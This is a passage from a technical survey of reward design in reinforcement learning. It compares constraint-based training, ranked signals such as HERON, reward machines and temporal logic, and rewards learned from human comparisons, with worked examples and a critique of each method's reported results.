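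The move from Raibo to the heavier ANYmal C is the fairest test of reuse. With the twelve-term reward, ANYmal C had tracked commands poorly and held an odd posture. A limit on joint angles means the same thing on both robots. With constraints and the same weights apart from the correction for mass, ANYmal C followed commands about as well as Raibo and kept its joints close to the intended posture.

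On Raibo itself, however, the constrained policy followed speed commands less accurately than the policy with twelve hand-tuned terms, with an average error of 0.50 compared with 0.36. Kim and colleagues traced this to the formula for the tracking reward, one of the few terms that constraints had not replaced. They had used a squared error, while the twelve-term reward used an exponential function that reacts more sharply to small errors. After they switched to the exponential function and chose new weights for tracking and torque, the error fell to 0.37, with similar torque use. With these settings, the error on ANYmal C was 0.55, so the transfer was good but not perfect.

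Constraints also add computing time, because the algorithm has to estimate the future cost for each one. With ten constraints, using a separate neural network for each estimate added 25% to the rest of the training time. A single network with ten outputs added only about 10%, and the trained policies earned similar rewards. Of a 24-hour training run, the separate networks would take up roughly five hours and the single network roughly two.

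People still had to set many of the limits. The software could read the permitted motor speeds and torques from the file that describes each robot. But the engineers chose foot clearance according to the robot's size, allowed Atlas more slippage because its feet are box-shaped, and took the range of its hip joints from videos of it walking. They set two speed limits after looking at training logs. This is easier than balancing twelve weights, though it relies on knowing the robot.

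### Stating the whole task as limits

*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi et al., 2025) removed the reward altogether. If J_R is zero, the Lagrangian contains only the constraints, and the multipliers balance the parts of the task against each other. The robot, Tachyon 3, has six extendable legs with wheels and had to stand up from a random pose. One group of constraints required each joint to end within 0.001 radians or 1 millimetre of its target. Others forbade falling over, hitting the floor with the body and swinging a leg faster than 2 radians per second. A final constraint required the robot to finish level.

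Ishihara and colleagues compared this approach with five hand-written rewards, each of which combined a term for the pose with a penalty for falling. To make the comparison fair, they gave the constrained version only the limits on the final pose and falling. They scored the robot's last position as 1 / (1 + distance from the upright pose). From the two starting poses they show, the best hand-written reward scored 0.75 and the constraints scored 0.93, which means the robot ended more than four times as far from the upright pose with the hand-written reward. Five attempts are few, and they accept that some other reward function might work.

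Adding the remaining constraints reduced the robot's final tilt from about 4 degrees in one direction and 6 in the other to less than 0.1 degrees. The fastest leg movement fell from 3.0 to 1.7 radians per second. The pose score dropped slightly, from 0.925 to 0.896, so the requirements still conflicted. The policy also worked on the real robot without further training, from all 19 starting poses tested.

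The researchers could see from the multipliers which requirements were difficult. The multiplier for falling stopped growing early because the robot soon learned not to fall. The one for finishing level rose and later declined, while those for the pose, body contact and leg speed kept growing. A designer can use such a log to find a limit that may be too strict, or one that has a multiplier of zero and isn't affecting the behaviour.

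### Staying within limits during training

With the Lagrangian method, the agent typically has to break a limit before the multiplier grows. That does no harm in simulation, but a heavy robot learning in the real world could fall and break. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, present a rule called ROGER that raises the penalty weights before the robot reaches a limit. It compares a cautious estimate p of each penalty with its limit τ:

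Δ = (p₁/τ₁)² + (p₂/τ₂)² + …, up to a maximum of 1

The main reward gets a weight of 1 − Δ, and the penalties share the rest in proportion to their squared ratios. Suppose a robot may tilt by 10 degrees in each direction and currently tilts 5 degrees sideways and 2.5 degrees forwards. The squared ratios are 0.25 and 0.06, which add up to 0.31, so speed gets a weight of 0.69. If the sideways tilt reaches 10 degrees, the weight on speed drops to zero, and the robot learns only to straighten up. The weights can change within a single stride, and calculating them adds about 0.03% to data collection time.

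Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong tested ROGER on a simulated four-legged robot weighing 60 kilograms, with a tilt limit of about 11 degrees. They tuned the competing methods with a grid search. With an ordinary multiplier update, the robot tilted by around 20 degrees during training. Carefully tuned fixed penalties and CRPO, a method that ignores the main reward whenever a penalty gets too high, both kept the robot almost entirely within the limit, but it reached only about 0.3 metres per second. With ROGER it reached 0.6, as fast as when trained for speed alone, with one violation in 50,000 steps. They report this as a 50% gain, but by these figures the speed doubled.

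The real robot then learned to walk from scratch in five trials of almost an hour each, including pauses to turn it around, and never fell. After about 40 minutes it walked at 0.3 metres per second. A wheeled frame with slack ropes followed it in case it fell.

The results were less consistent on standard simulated robots. A one-legged hopper travelled 20% further than with the benchmark's default reward and used 57% less torque, but it could still fall during training. A two-legged "half cheetah" doubled its distance. A four-legged "ant" used 58% more torque, and its 10% gain in distance could easily have been chance. The researchers left out the humanoid because it didn't learn to walk properly with their training settings. ROGER works best when the ideal behaviour involves almost no penalty, as with tilting, and when small changes in the policy don't suddenly make the robot unstable.

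Another approach, Constraints as Terminations, gives an episode some chance of ending when the agent breaks a limit, so the agent risks losing all later reward. It works with a standard training algorithm and needs no extra cost estimates. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, partly because methods with a separate cost estimate for each limit become harder to train as limits are added.

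Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also found a problem with this method. It scales the reward down during a violation, which shrinks any penalties in the reward too. If high power use carries a penalty of −2 and a violation halves the reward, the penalty falls to −1. They therefore rewrote every penalty as a positive reward for good behaviour, such as low power use, so that a violation always reduces the robot's reward. Their policy spent up to ten times less time outside its soft limits than one without constraints, and it never broke a hard limit.

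### When constraints fail

The most obvious failure is setting a limit that no policy can meet. That constraint's multiplier then rises without end or, if the algorithm normalises the multipliers, the constraint takes most of the weight from everything else. Two limits can also be reasonable separately but impossible to meet together, such as a minimum foot clearance and a very low energy limit. Relaxing the limit with the fastest-growing multiplier is a sensible first step, but a rising multiplier can also mean that the agent needs more time. Very strict limits can slow training even when the agent can meet them. When Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong halved the hopper's limits, it spent longer reducing its penalties before it began to travel further.

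Multipliers can be unstable even with sensible limits, and the choice of training algorithm matters a lot. Ishihara and colleagues couldn't get their robot to stand up with PPO-Lagrangian, which combines multipliers with PPO, or with Constraints as Terminations. An algorithm that reuses old experience and predicts the whole range of possible returns worked best. Huang and colleagues compared four constrained methods on their walking humanoid, and PPO-Lagrangian performed best. One likely reason for the difference is that several of the limits for standing up applied only at the last step of an episode. On a simple pendulum task, PPO-Lagrangian also failed when the limit applied only at the end. Nobody can yet pick the right algorithm from the task description alone, so a team may save time on tuning weights but use some of it to try different algorithms.

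An average can also hide rare disasters. A 1% limit on time in lava allows an agent to touch lava briefly in every episode, or to spend one episode in a hundred entirely in lava. An indicator cost also assigns the same value to a light touch and a violent crash. A designer who cares about the difference needs a separate limit for severe events and enough test episodes to measure how often they happen.

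Finally, some goals are quantities to maximise rather than limits to meet. Without a reward, once a policy meets every constraint, nothing in training pushes it to improve further. Ishihara and colleagues say that their approach is poorly suited to pure maximisation, such as walking as fast as possible, and suggest combining constraints with a reward for that. A designer could instead require 2 metres per second, but would have to know that the robot can reach 2 and wouldn't find out whether it could reach 3. With two goals of this kind, such as speed and comfort, the designer still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

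## Ranking signals or staging the task

A designer who can't say how much speed to give up for comfort may still know which of the two matters more. The designer can then rank the signals, and a program uses the ranking to compare trajectories. A reward model learns from these comparisons. If a task is hard to reward because its steps have to happen in a certain order, the designer can divide it into stages and give each stage a simple reward.

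### Comparing trajectories with a ranking

HERON, a method by Bukharin and colleagues, starts from a list of signals ranked by importance. To compare two trajectories, a program adds up the first signal along each one. If the totals differ by more than a set margin, the better trajectory wins. Otherwise the program moves on to the second signal, and so on down the list. It discards any pair that ties on every signal.

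Suppose a designer ranks queue length first and waiting time second, and the program compares two recordings of a junction:

| Signal | Recording 1 | Recording 2 | Difference | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue length | 40 | 42 | 2 | 5 | Tie |
| Waiting time | 300 | 220 | 80 | 50 | Recording 2 wins |

Without margins, recording 1 would have won because of a difference of two cars.

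A reward model is trained on these results with the Bradley–Terry formula, and the policy then learns from the model's rewards. Labeling takes almost no human effort, because a program produces the labels and nobody has to watch the trajectories. As the policy improves, the program can compare new trajectories and update the reward model.

By default, each margin is the standard deviation of its signal across the recorded trajectories. If a signal has a bell-shaped distribution, just over half of all pairs tie on it, so the comparison often moves to the next signal. In the traffic experiments, each level of the ranking decided roughly the same share of the pairs.

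Margins can also produce contradictory labels. With the same two margins, take three recordings:

| Recording | Queue length | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 300 |
| B | 44 | 240 |
| C | 48 | 180 |

B beats A and C beats B on waiting time, because the queue lengths in each pair are too similar to matter. But A beats C on queue length, so no reward function can fit all three labels. If each pair appears equally often in the training data, the reward model fits the labels best by giving all three recordings the same return.

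### HERON on four kinds of task

Bukharin and colleagues tested HERON in experiments from 2023 and 2024. In the traffic simulation, four agents each controlled a junction in a two-by-two grid. The researchers scored every policy with a reward from earlier research that combines six signals with hand-set weights. HERON's policies scored higher than policies trained on a weighted sum with steadily decreasing weights, and higher than policies trained directly on the scoring reward.

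That last result is surprising, since a policy trained on the scoring reward should be hard to beat. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that a weighted sum can mask a large change in one signal. Training also lasted only three episodes of 3,000 steps, so HERON's reward may have been easier to learn from.

Changing the ranking changed the behaviour in the expected direction. The researchers always ranked the number of cars getting through first, and put queue length, waiting time or delay second. Whichever signal they moved up improved greatly. But when they ranked waiting time low, the scores became unstable, because the policy could leave some cars waiting a long time. A designer still has to watch the trained policy and may have to revise the ranking.

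HERON's policies were also more robust to changing conditions. Halfway through training, the researchers changed the speed limit from 35 miles per hour to 25, 30, 40 or 45. HERON's policies kept scoring well at every new limit. Policies trained on a weighted sum were sensitive to the change at the learning rate that had worked best before it. A learning rate a hundred times smaller made them steadier, but they learned more slowly and scored lower.

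This is probably because HERON doesn't depend on the scale of the signals. If waiting times double, their term in a weighted sum doubles too, which changes the balance between signals and the size of the policy updates. HERON's labels depend only on which trajectory is better and whether the difference exceeds the margin. If the designer recalculates the margin from the new data, it doubles along with the waiting times and the labels stay the same. Renormalising the signals during training might have helped the weighted sum too, but the researchers didn't report testing this.

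For code generation, HERON gave top priority to the share of tests a program passed, followed by the type of error and then the program's similarity to an expert's solution. The strongest competing reward, CodeRL, had four hand-set values: −1 for a program that doesn't compile, −0.6 for one that crashes, −0.3 for one that fails a test and 1 for one that passes them all. On 5,000 programming problems, the model trained with HERON solved 1.72% at the first attempt and 10.19% within 50 attempts, compared with 1.71% and 9.81% for the model trained with CodeRL. The gain was statistically significant only when the models had many attempts. The models were also small and are now badly outdated.

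The gain was larger when the researchers trained Phi-2, a small language model, to follow instructions. They used an existing set of responses that people had rated for correctness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and ranked the ratings in that order. Four automated judges compared the trained models' responses with those of the model before this training, so a 50% win rate would mean no improvement. HERON's average win rate was 64.6%, against 57.1% for decreasing weights and 56.1% for equal weights.

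The ranking may not fully explain this advantage, because the training algorithms also differed. The HERON version used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, while both weighted versions used REINFORCE. A fair test of the ranking would use the same algorithm for every version.

Four simulated robots gave HERON a harder test, because their signals have no obvious order of importance. The table compares scores on the benchmark's own reward:

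| Robot | Benchmark's reward | Decreasing weights | HERON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Hopper | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Pendulum | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

HERON did at least as well as the decreasing weights on every robot. On the half-cheetah, though, it scored about a third lower than the benchmark's own weights. That robot has only two signals, progress and power use, so a designer could tune the single free weight directly.

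### Slower training, less tuning

HERON makes an average training run 25% longer, mostly because it has to train the reward model. Comparing the trajectories takes very little time, and reinforcement learning has to collect them anyway. In return, HERON needs less tuning. On the traffic task, Bayesian optimisation of the reward weights could also train good policies, but it took 5 to 15 times as many tuning iterations.

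This comparison covers only the traffic task, and it favours HERON because HERON was given the ranking, while the search started with no information about which signals mattered. In a second version, HERON was given only the set of the three most important signals, which leaves six possible orders. It still did better than the weighted sums, so the advantage doesn't depend on having the exact order. But even a partial ranking is information that the search lacked.

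The researchers also built the ranking into a weighted sum by making each weight a fixed fraction of the one before. With a fraction of 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, so the sixth is 1/32 of the first. This leaves only one number to tune, but it rules out many sensible choices, such as two equal weights followed by a much smaller one. A Bayesian search over all the weights that respect the ranking would have been a stronger baseline.

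The simple weighted-sum baseline may also take little enough computing time for some teams. The researchers tried ten fractions, which takes ten ordinary runs. HERON would use less computing time only if it needed fewer than eight runs. The weighted sum's main drawback is the quality of the result, since Bukharin and colleagues report that it often performed worse than HERON and was very sensitive to the fraction.

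All the traffic policies were scored with an existing hand-weighted reward. A team that needs HERON because it has no such reward needs another way to tell when the ranking is good enough, such as watching the policy or logging each signal separately.

HERON also has settings of its own:

- **Margins.** Each signal has one. Values from zero to two standard deviations worked well in the researchers' tests.
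- **Reward scaling.** For code generation, the researchers multiplied the learned reward by α³ if a program passed every test, α² if it failed a test and α if it caused an error. They tried values of 1, 2 and 3 for α. At 3, the multipliers are 27, 9 and 3.
- **Retraining schedule.** On the traffic task, the gap between reward-model updates started at about 100 steps and grew by 30% each time. On simpler control tasks, the researchers updated the model every 400 steps.

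For a reward with six signals, HERON has six margins to set, while a weighted sum has only five free weights because the designer can fix one at 1. HERON therefore saves tuning only if its default margins work. But margins are easier to interpret than weights, since a traffic engineer can judge whether a difference of five cars matters.

The scaling needs more care because a Bradley–Terry model's zero point is arbitrary. A program that passes every test could still have a negative reward, and multiplying that reward by 27 would lower it further.

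Retraining matters because a reward model can become unreliable when the policy changes. In one experiment, the model's accuracy fell sharply at step 1,000, when the policy stopped acting randomly and began to use what it had learned.

### Enforcing the ranking during training

HERON's reward model combines the signals into one number again, so a policy can still trade some of a high-ranked signal for enough of a lower-ranked one. Newer methods try to prevent this by enforcing the order in each policy update. Such an order is called lexicographic because it works like a dictionary's, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

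Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, give each objective its own reward and calculate its gradient, the direction of policy change that would improve that objective fastest. The algorithm starts with the gradient of the lowest-priority objective and removes any part that would harm a higher one. With two objectives, the update is:

d = g₂ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₁|²)·g₁, if g₁·g₂ is negative

Suppose a policy has two adjustable numers, with a safety gradient g₁ of (1, 0) and a goal-reaching gradient g₂ of (−1, 1). Following g₂ would make the robot less safe. Because the dot product g₁·g₂ is −1, the formula adds (1, 0) to g₂, which gives (0, 1). A small enough step in this direction makes the robot better at reaching the goal without making it less safe.

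This update doesn't make the robot safer either, so a robot that already hits obstacles could keep hitting them. The algorithm therefore picks at random how far down the ranked list of objectives to go for each update. With three objectives, at least a third of the updates train only the most important one.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation around an obstacle. After a million steps, it completed every objective in the right order, while two earlier lexicographic methods failed. One needed thresholds suited to the scale of the rewards, and the other was sensitive to the settings of its Lagrange multipliers. Finding the update direction took about a millisecond with one goal but around three seconds with 100 goals.

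These were all small two-dimensional tasks with a fixed order of priorities. A strict order can also be too rigid, since it sacrifices any amount of speed to avoid a trivial loss of safety. HERON's margins allow for such differences. In LPPG-RL, a designer can permit a small loss on the higher-priority objective, but then has to choose its size.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies strict rankings to language models too, using a set of specialist models that are each good at particular objectives. When the model in training writes a response, the method finds the most important objective on which the response falls short, and the matching specialist corrects the response token by token. If a correction conflicts with the specialist for a higher-priority objective, the method adjusts it. This avoids choosing weights, but somebody has to supply the specialists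 first.

*EvoIdeator* (2026) instead builds the ranking into the reward formula. It trains a language model to propose scientific ideas and checks each one against nine yes-or-no criteria, five primary and four secondary. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of criteria it meets.

As printed, this formula can reverse the priorities. An idea that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones earns 7. If it then meets a fourth primary criterion, its reward drops to 4, and even an idea that meets all five primary criteria earns only 5. Adding 4 to the reward whenever an idea meets at least four primary criteria would fix this, because those ideas would then earn at least 8. Calculating the reward for a few made-up cases before training is enough to find such a mistake.

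### Describing a task in stages

Some tasks need memory more than a ranking of signals. Suppose a delivery robot has to collect a parcel and take it to a customer. The robot should earn a reward for reaching the customer only if it has already collected the parcel, but its position doesn't show whether it has. A reward machine tracks the current stage of the task. It lists the stages, the events that move the task from one stage to the next, and the reward for each move. The policy also receives the current stage as an input, so it can choose the next action without a record of the whole trajectory.

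The designer has to write the list of stages and a labelling function, which detects events from the robot's sensor readings. For the delivery robot, it might output "parcel on board" when a weight sensor reads more than 500 grams.

DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules*, used reward machines to teach a four-legged robot six gaits. In a trot, diagonally opposite feet move together, so the machine needs only two stages:

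```
           front-left and back-right feet down, other two up
Stage 1  ─────────────────────────────────────────────────────▶  Stage 2

           front-right and back-left feet down, other two up
Stage 1  ◀─────────────────────────────────────────────────────  Stage 2
```

If the robot's feet are in any other position, it stays in the same stage. It earns an ordinary walking reward at every step, and when it moves to the next stage, the machine multiplies that step's reward by 1,000. This works as a bonus only if the walking reward is positive, because multiplying a negative reward would create a huge penalty.

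A gait repeats, so the robot can collect the bonus again and again. Without a limit, it would move its feet as quickly as possible, since halving the time per stage nearly doubles the reward. DeFazio and colleagues therefore set a minimum number of control steps before the robot can enter the next stage. For most gaits, this minimum varied from 6 to 12 control steps during training, or 0.12 to 0.24 seconds. The policy received the minimum as an input, so an operator could change the robot's rhythm while it walked.

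The walking reward still had eight hand-set weights, on terms such as speed, torque and time in the air, but DeFazio and colleagues used the same weights and bonus for all six gaits. To get a new gait, they only had to describe a new sequence of foot positions. No gait needed more than five stages. Two of the gaits, which they called Three-One and Half-Bound, were new to research on walking robots.

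For comparison, they trained policies that earned the same rewards but weren't given the current stage. One version got nothing in its place, another was given which feet were on the ground, and a third was also given the previous 12 control steps. Including the stage made learning faster for all six gaits. The gap was largest for Half-Bound, which has the most complicated machine.

This shows that the policy benefits from knowing the stage. The version with a history may have had too little of it, because twelve steps cover only 0.24 seconds and a single stage lasts at least that long at the slowest rhythm. The researchers didn't test whether a reward machine beats a carefully tuned gait reward, or measure how long it took to write the machines.

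All six policies worked on a real Unitree A1 robot on an outdoor walkway without further training. Energy use depended on the gait. On flat ground in simulation, trotting used less than half as much energy per metre as Half-Bound. On steep slopes, pacing, in which the two legs on the same side move together, used the least.

### Adding deadlines with temporal logic

A list of stages says what has to happen and in what order, but many tasks also have time limits. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. Its basic statements compare a measurement with a threshold, and its operators describe when each statement must be true. A requirement to return to the centre after visiting either end of a track looks like this:

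G( (x ≥ 3 or x ≤ −3) ⟹ F[0,30] (−2 ≤ x ≤ 2) )

G means "always", and F[0,30] means "at some point within the next 30 steps". So whenever the robot's position x is at least 3 units from the centre, the robot must be back within 2 units of the centre at most 30 steps later.

The logic also gives each trajectory a robustness score, which measures how far the trajectory is from breaking a requirement. If a robot must always stay within 6 units of the centre and visits positions 1, 4 and 5.5, its score is 0.5, the smallest safety margin. If it then goes to 6.2, the score falls to −0.2.

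This score is awkward to use as a reward because it depends on the whole trajectory. Some methods give the policy a record of recent states, but the record becomes very large when deadlines are long. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) instead translates a formula into a reward machine with clocks. When the robot leaves the centre, for example, the machine starts a clock and checks whether the robot returns in time. The policy receives the current stages and clock readings, which take much less space than a full history.

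The machine gives a reward of r whenever the requirement is being met, and the discount factor at those steps is 1 − r. With r = 0.1, a policy that earns the reward at every step has a return of:

0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1

Bozkurt and colleagues proved that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 meets the specification with probability 1, a guarantee that a weighted sum doesn't offer. The guarantee doesn't cover lower returns. When a specification joins two requirements with "and", the machine divides the reward between them, so a policy that always meets one and always breaks the other could still earn about half the maximum.

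In simulated control tasks, this method learned faster than methods that use a history and met long specifications more often. All the requirements concerned a single measured position, so the experiments don't show how well the method handles many measurements at once. The designer also has to choose r, the number of clocks the machine can track and how gradually a statement changes from false to true near its threshold.

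Writing the specification demands more of the designer, who has to find a measurement for every requirement, choose thresholds and deadlines, and combine them correctly. A formula can look right and still allow useless behaviour. The example above requires the robot to return after visiting either end, but a robot that never leaves the centre also satisfies it. Bozkurt and colleagues' full specification therefore also requires the robot to visit one end and then the other. As with constraints, it helps to ask how little a policy could do without breaking any rule.

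### Writing reward machines automatically

Language models can now do much of the work of writing a reward machine. In *ARM-FM* (Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), one model reads a task description and an image of the environment, then writes the stages, the code for detecting events and a short instruction for each stage. A second model criticises the result, and a person can also correct it.

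Agents using machines written by GPT-4o solved grid puzzles, such as finding keys to open a series of doors, on which all the competing methods failed. In a game similar to Minecraft, an agent had to gather wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond. The game rewarded only the diamond, and an agent with only that reward made little progress. Adding rewards for the earlier stages let the agent complete the whole task consistently.

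On robot-arm tasks, the generated machines usually led to higher success rates than a sparse reward. Castanyer and colleagues didn't compare them with well-tuned dense rewards on those tasks, so it isn't clear how close the machines come to an expert's work.

The policy also received the instruction for its current stage as a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Similar instructions have similar numbers, so the policy could reuse what it had learned. In one test, an agent solved a new task made of familiar stages without further training.

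Code that detects events usually needs the simulator's internal data, which a real robot doesn't have. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a vision-language model to detect events from images. A language model writes the reward machine, which matched an expert's in 114 of 120 attempts. The other six machines were malformed.

Parac and colleagues compared this with using a vision-language model to judge the whole task at once. The table gives success rates on four of their twelve tasks:

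| Task | Judging the whole task (best version) | Reward machine | Reward machine with perfect event labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit three coloured triangles in order | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a drawer and a window | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 10% | 53% | 97% |
| Pick up three coloured boxes in order | 21% | 74% | 75% |

Dividing the task into stages clearly helped, even on the third task, where the vision-language model struggled to tell whether the drawer and window were closed. But experts wrote the machines used to train these policies. The researchers tested automatic writing of the machines separately, so the success rates don't include the effect of a badly written machine.

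Even infrequent labelling errors can do a lot of damage because one can occur at any step. If a detector wrongly reports an event at 2% of steps, and the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one false report within 50 steps. A single false report can move the machine to the wrong stage and reward the robot for something it hasn't done.

RM-VLM therefore tracks a probability for every stage instead of committing to one. It also gives little weight to physically impossible reports, such as a locked drawer being open. On the task of opening the drawer and window, this raised the success rate from 59% to 98%.

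Calculating these probabilities requires the detector's error rate for each event, which Parac and colleagues estimated from a small set of correctly labelled recordings. A team using the method on a new robot would have to collect and label its own recordings. The method works best when the events are easy to recognise in a single image.

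## Learning the reward from human comparisons

Some behaviour is easy to judge but hard to describe with ranked signals or stages. Most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one, but few could say how to weigh height against rotation. For such tasks, a designer can train a reward model on people's comparisons. The designer then doesn't have to choose reward weights, but does have to collect the comparisons and choose the reward model's settings.

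### The procedure

Before 2017, researchers had trained only fairly simple policies from human comparisons. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* made the approach work with deep neural networks, using this cycle:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and the system records its trajectories.
2. The system selects pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long.
3. A person picks the better clip, calls them equal or skips the pair.
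4. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's predictions.
6. As the behaviour changes, the system sends new clips to the person.

The steps run in parallel, so training continues while the person is choosing.

People sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes a predicted probability of P to 0.9·P + 0.05. If the reward model gives one clip a 99.9% chance of being preferred and the person picks the other, the loss is 3.0 instead of 6.9, and the answer changes the reward model much less.

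As with HERON, the reward model needs updating as the policy changes. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

### The backflip

The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research, adds that the team spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand:

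reward = backward rotation × (1 + 0.3·height + 0.1·motor power + 0.05·backward speed)

Hopper learned to flip with this reward too, but OpenAI found the result a lot less elegant.

The figures are roughly consistent. In other experiments, contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so 900 comparisons would take 45 to 75 minutes. The 900 pairs of clips contain 30 to 60 minutes of video, which is about 0.7% to 1.4% of the robot's roughly 70 hours of simulated experience. This is close to the paper's figure of less than 1% for the share of the agent's experience that people judged.

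The comparison still covers only one task. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the two flips by eye. The labelling time also doesn't include the time spent building the software.

On eight standard simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons per task worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. On seven Atari games, training on 5,500 comparisons per game gave mixed results. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human comparisons worked better than training the same kind of agent on the real score. An untrained agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

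### Getting by with fewer labels

A policy that moves at random gives people little to choose between, so early comparisons teach the reward model little. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) lets the agent explore before asking anyone to judge it. During this phase, the agent earns more reward the further it gets from states it has already visited. PEBBLE also stores all the agent's experience and recalculates the rewards whenever the reward model changes, so the policy can keep learning from old experience, which the 2017 algorithms couldn't do.

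PEBBLE matched training on the true reward in three walking and running tasks, using 1,400 labels from a program that applied that reward. Lee and colleagues also taught Hopper a backflip with 50 human comparisons. Both teams judged their backflips by eye, so the drop from 900 comparisons to 50 is only a rough measure of progress. Lee's team used another 200 comparisons to correct a fault in a benchmark's hand-written reward, which a two-legged robot had maximised by walking on one leg.

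PEBBLE performs less well on some tasks. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers provided 400 comparisons on a simulated window-opening task. PEBBLE performed poorly, while a method that learned a correction to a rough hand-written reward succeeded more often. *SENIOR* (2025) instead selects clips with clearly different movements, which people can compare more easily.

Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, needed only 5 to 10 comparisons per task. Their method, VOTP, starts with a large set of recorded behaviour. A pretrained video model turns each clip into a list of numbers, and a program matches unlabelled clips to labelled ones with similar numbers. Suppose a person preferred clip A to clip B, and the program has to label clips C and D. It calculates how strongly the clips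 match:

| | Clip C | Clip D |
|---|---|---|
| Clip A (preferred) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Clip B | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The score for preferring C is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. The highest possible score here is 0.25, so the normalised score is 0.6. The program keeps the new label if the normalised score is above a threshold.

On simulated walking robots, ten labels alone gave an average score of 65.3. Adding thousands of these automatic labels raised it to 92.8, close to the 93.6 from training on the true reward. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the success rate rose from 31% to 68%, compared with 71% for the true reward. With a real robot arm, a person gave 5 comparisons for lifting a banana and 10 for opening a drawer. With the automatic labels, success rose from 50% to 80% on the first task and from 50% to 70% on the second. With only ten attempts each, these gains could be due to chance.

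The label count leaves out other human work. For each real task, someone recorded 50 attempts by steering the arm with a keyboard. Someone also has to tune the threshold, because a higher one removes more wrong labels but leaves fewer to learn from. *UBP2* (2026) notes that other label-saving methods also depend on recorded data, demonstrations or reward models from related tasks.

Software can also judge the comparisons. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna ranks three to five observations of a simulated robot at a time, and a ranking of five contains ten pairwise comparisons. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) uses a cheap model for the first labels and a more expensive judge only where the cheap model is uncertain.

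### Soft-TAC and mistaken labels

With few labels, each mistake matters more. Muslimani and colleagues turned the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the score they had tested as an aid to hand-tuning, into a loss for training reward models. They call it Soft-TAC:

loss = 1 − average of y·tanh(α·(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the predicted returns of two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. Tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shape, and α sets how steep it is. With a very large α, a pair adds 0 to the average loss if the reward model agrees with the person and 2 if it disagrees.

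The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability. Suppose the reward model gives the rejected trajectory a return 5 points higher than the preferred one. The cross-entropy loss is 5.0, and its slope, which determines how strongly the pair affects training, is 0.99. With α = 1, the Soft-TAC loss is almost at its maximum of 2 and its slope is only 0.0002, so the pair barely affects training. This helps if the label is wrong, but if the label is right, the reward model may never correct its mistake.

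Muslimani and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, mistaken labels don't change which reward function is best under Soft-TAC. The key is that the losses for a pair's two possible labels always add up to 2. If L is the loss with the correct label and η is the chance that the label is wrong, the expected loss is:

(1 − η)·L + η·(2 − L) = 2η + (1 − 2η)·L

With a 30% error rate and a very large α, the expected loss is 0.6 for ranking the pair correctly and 1.4 for ranking it wrongly. The correct ranking has the lower expected loss as long as the error rate is below 50%. The error rate can vary between pairs, for example if people make more mistakes when two clips look similar.

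The proof also requires α to grow without limit and the reward model to be able to fit every correct label. It concerns the expected loss, which amounts to assuming unlimited labels. The experiments used α = 1 and as few as 118 labels, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their results.

With α = 0.5, Soft-TAC is exactly twice an older loss, the mean absolute error between the label and the Bradley–Terry probability. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) also recommends mean absolute error for noisy labels, citing the same 2017 theorem by Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry that Soft-TAC's proof uses.

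The table compares policies trained with each kind of reward:

| Task and measure | Labelled pairs | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 148 | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Reacher, return | about 9,900 per person | −30.6 | −23.3 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, return | about 5,700 per person | 991 | 1,011 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time | 1,429 | 277.7 s | 270.7 s | 276.0 s |

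There was no statistically significant difference between the two losses on any of the first three tasks, although Reacher came close (p = 0.055). Both learned rewards also did much worse than the default rewards there. The researchers derived the thousands of labels for Reacher and Hopper from roughly 110 to 160 ratings per person, so the labels took less work than it seems.

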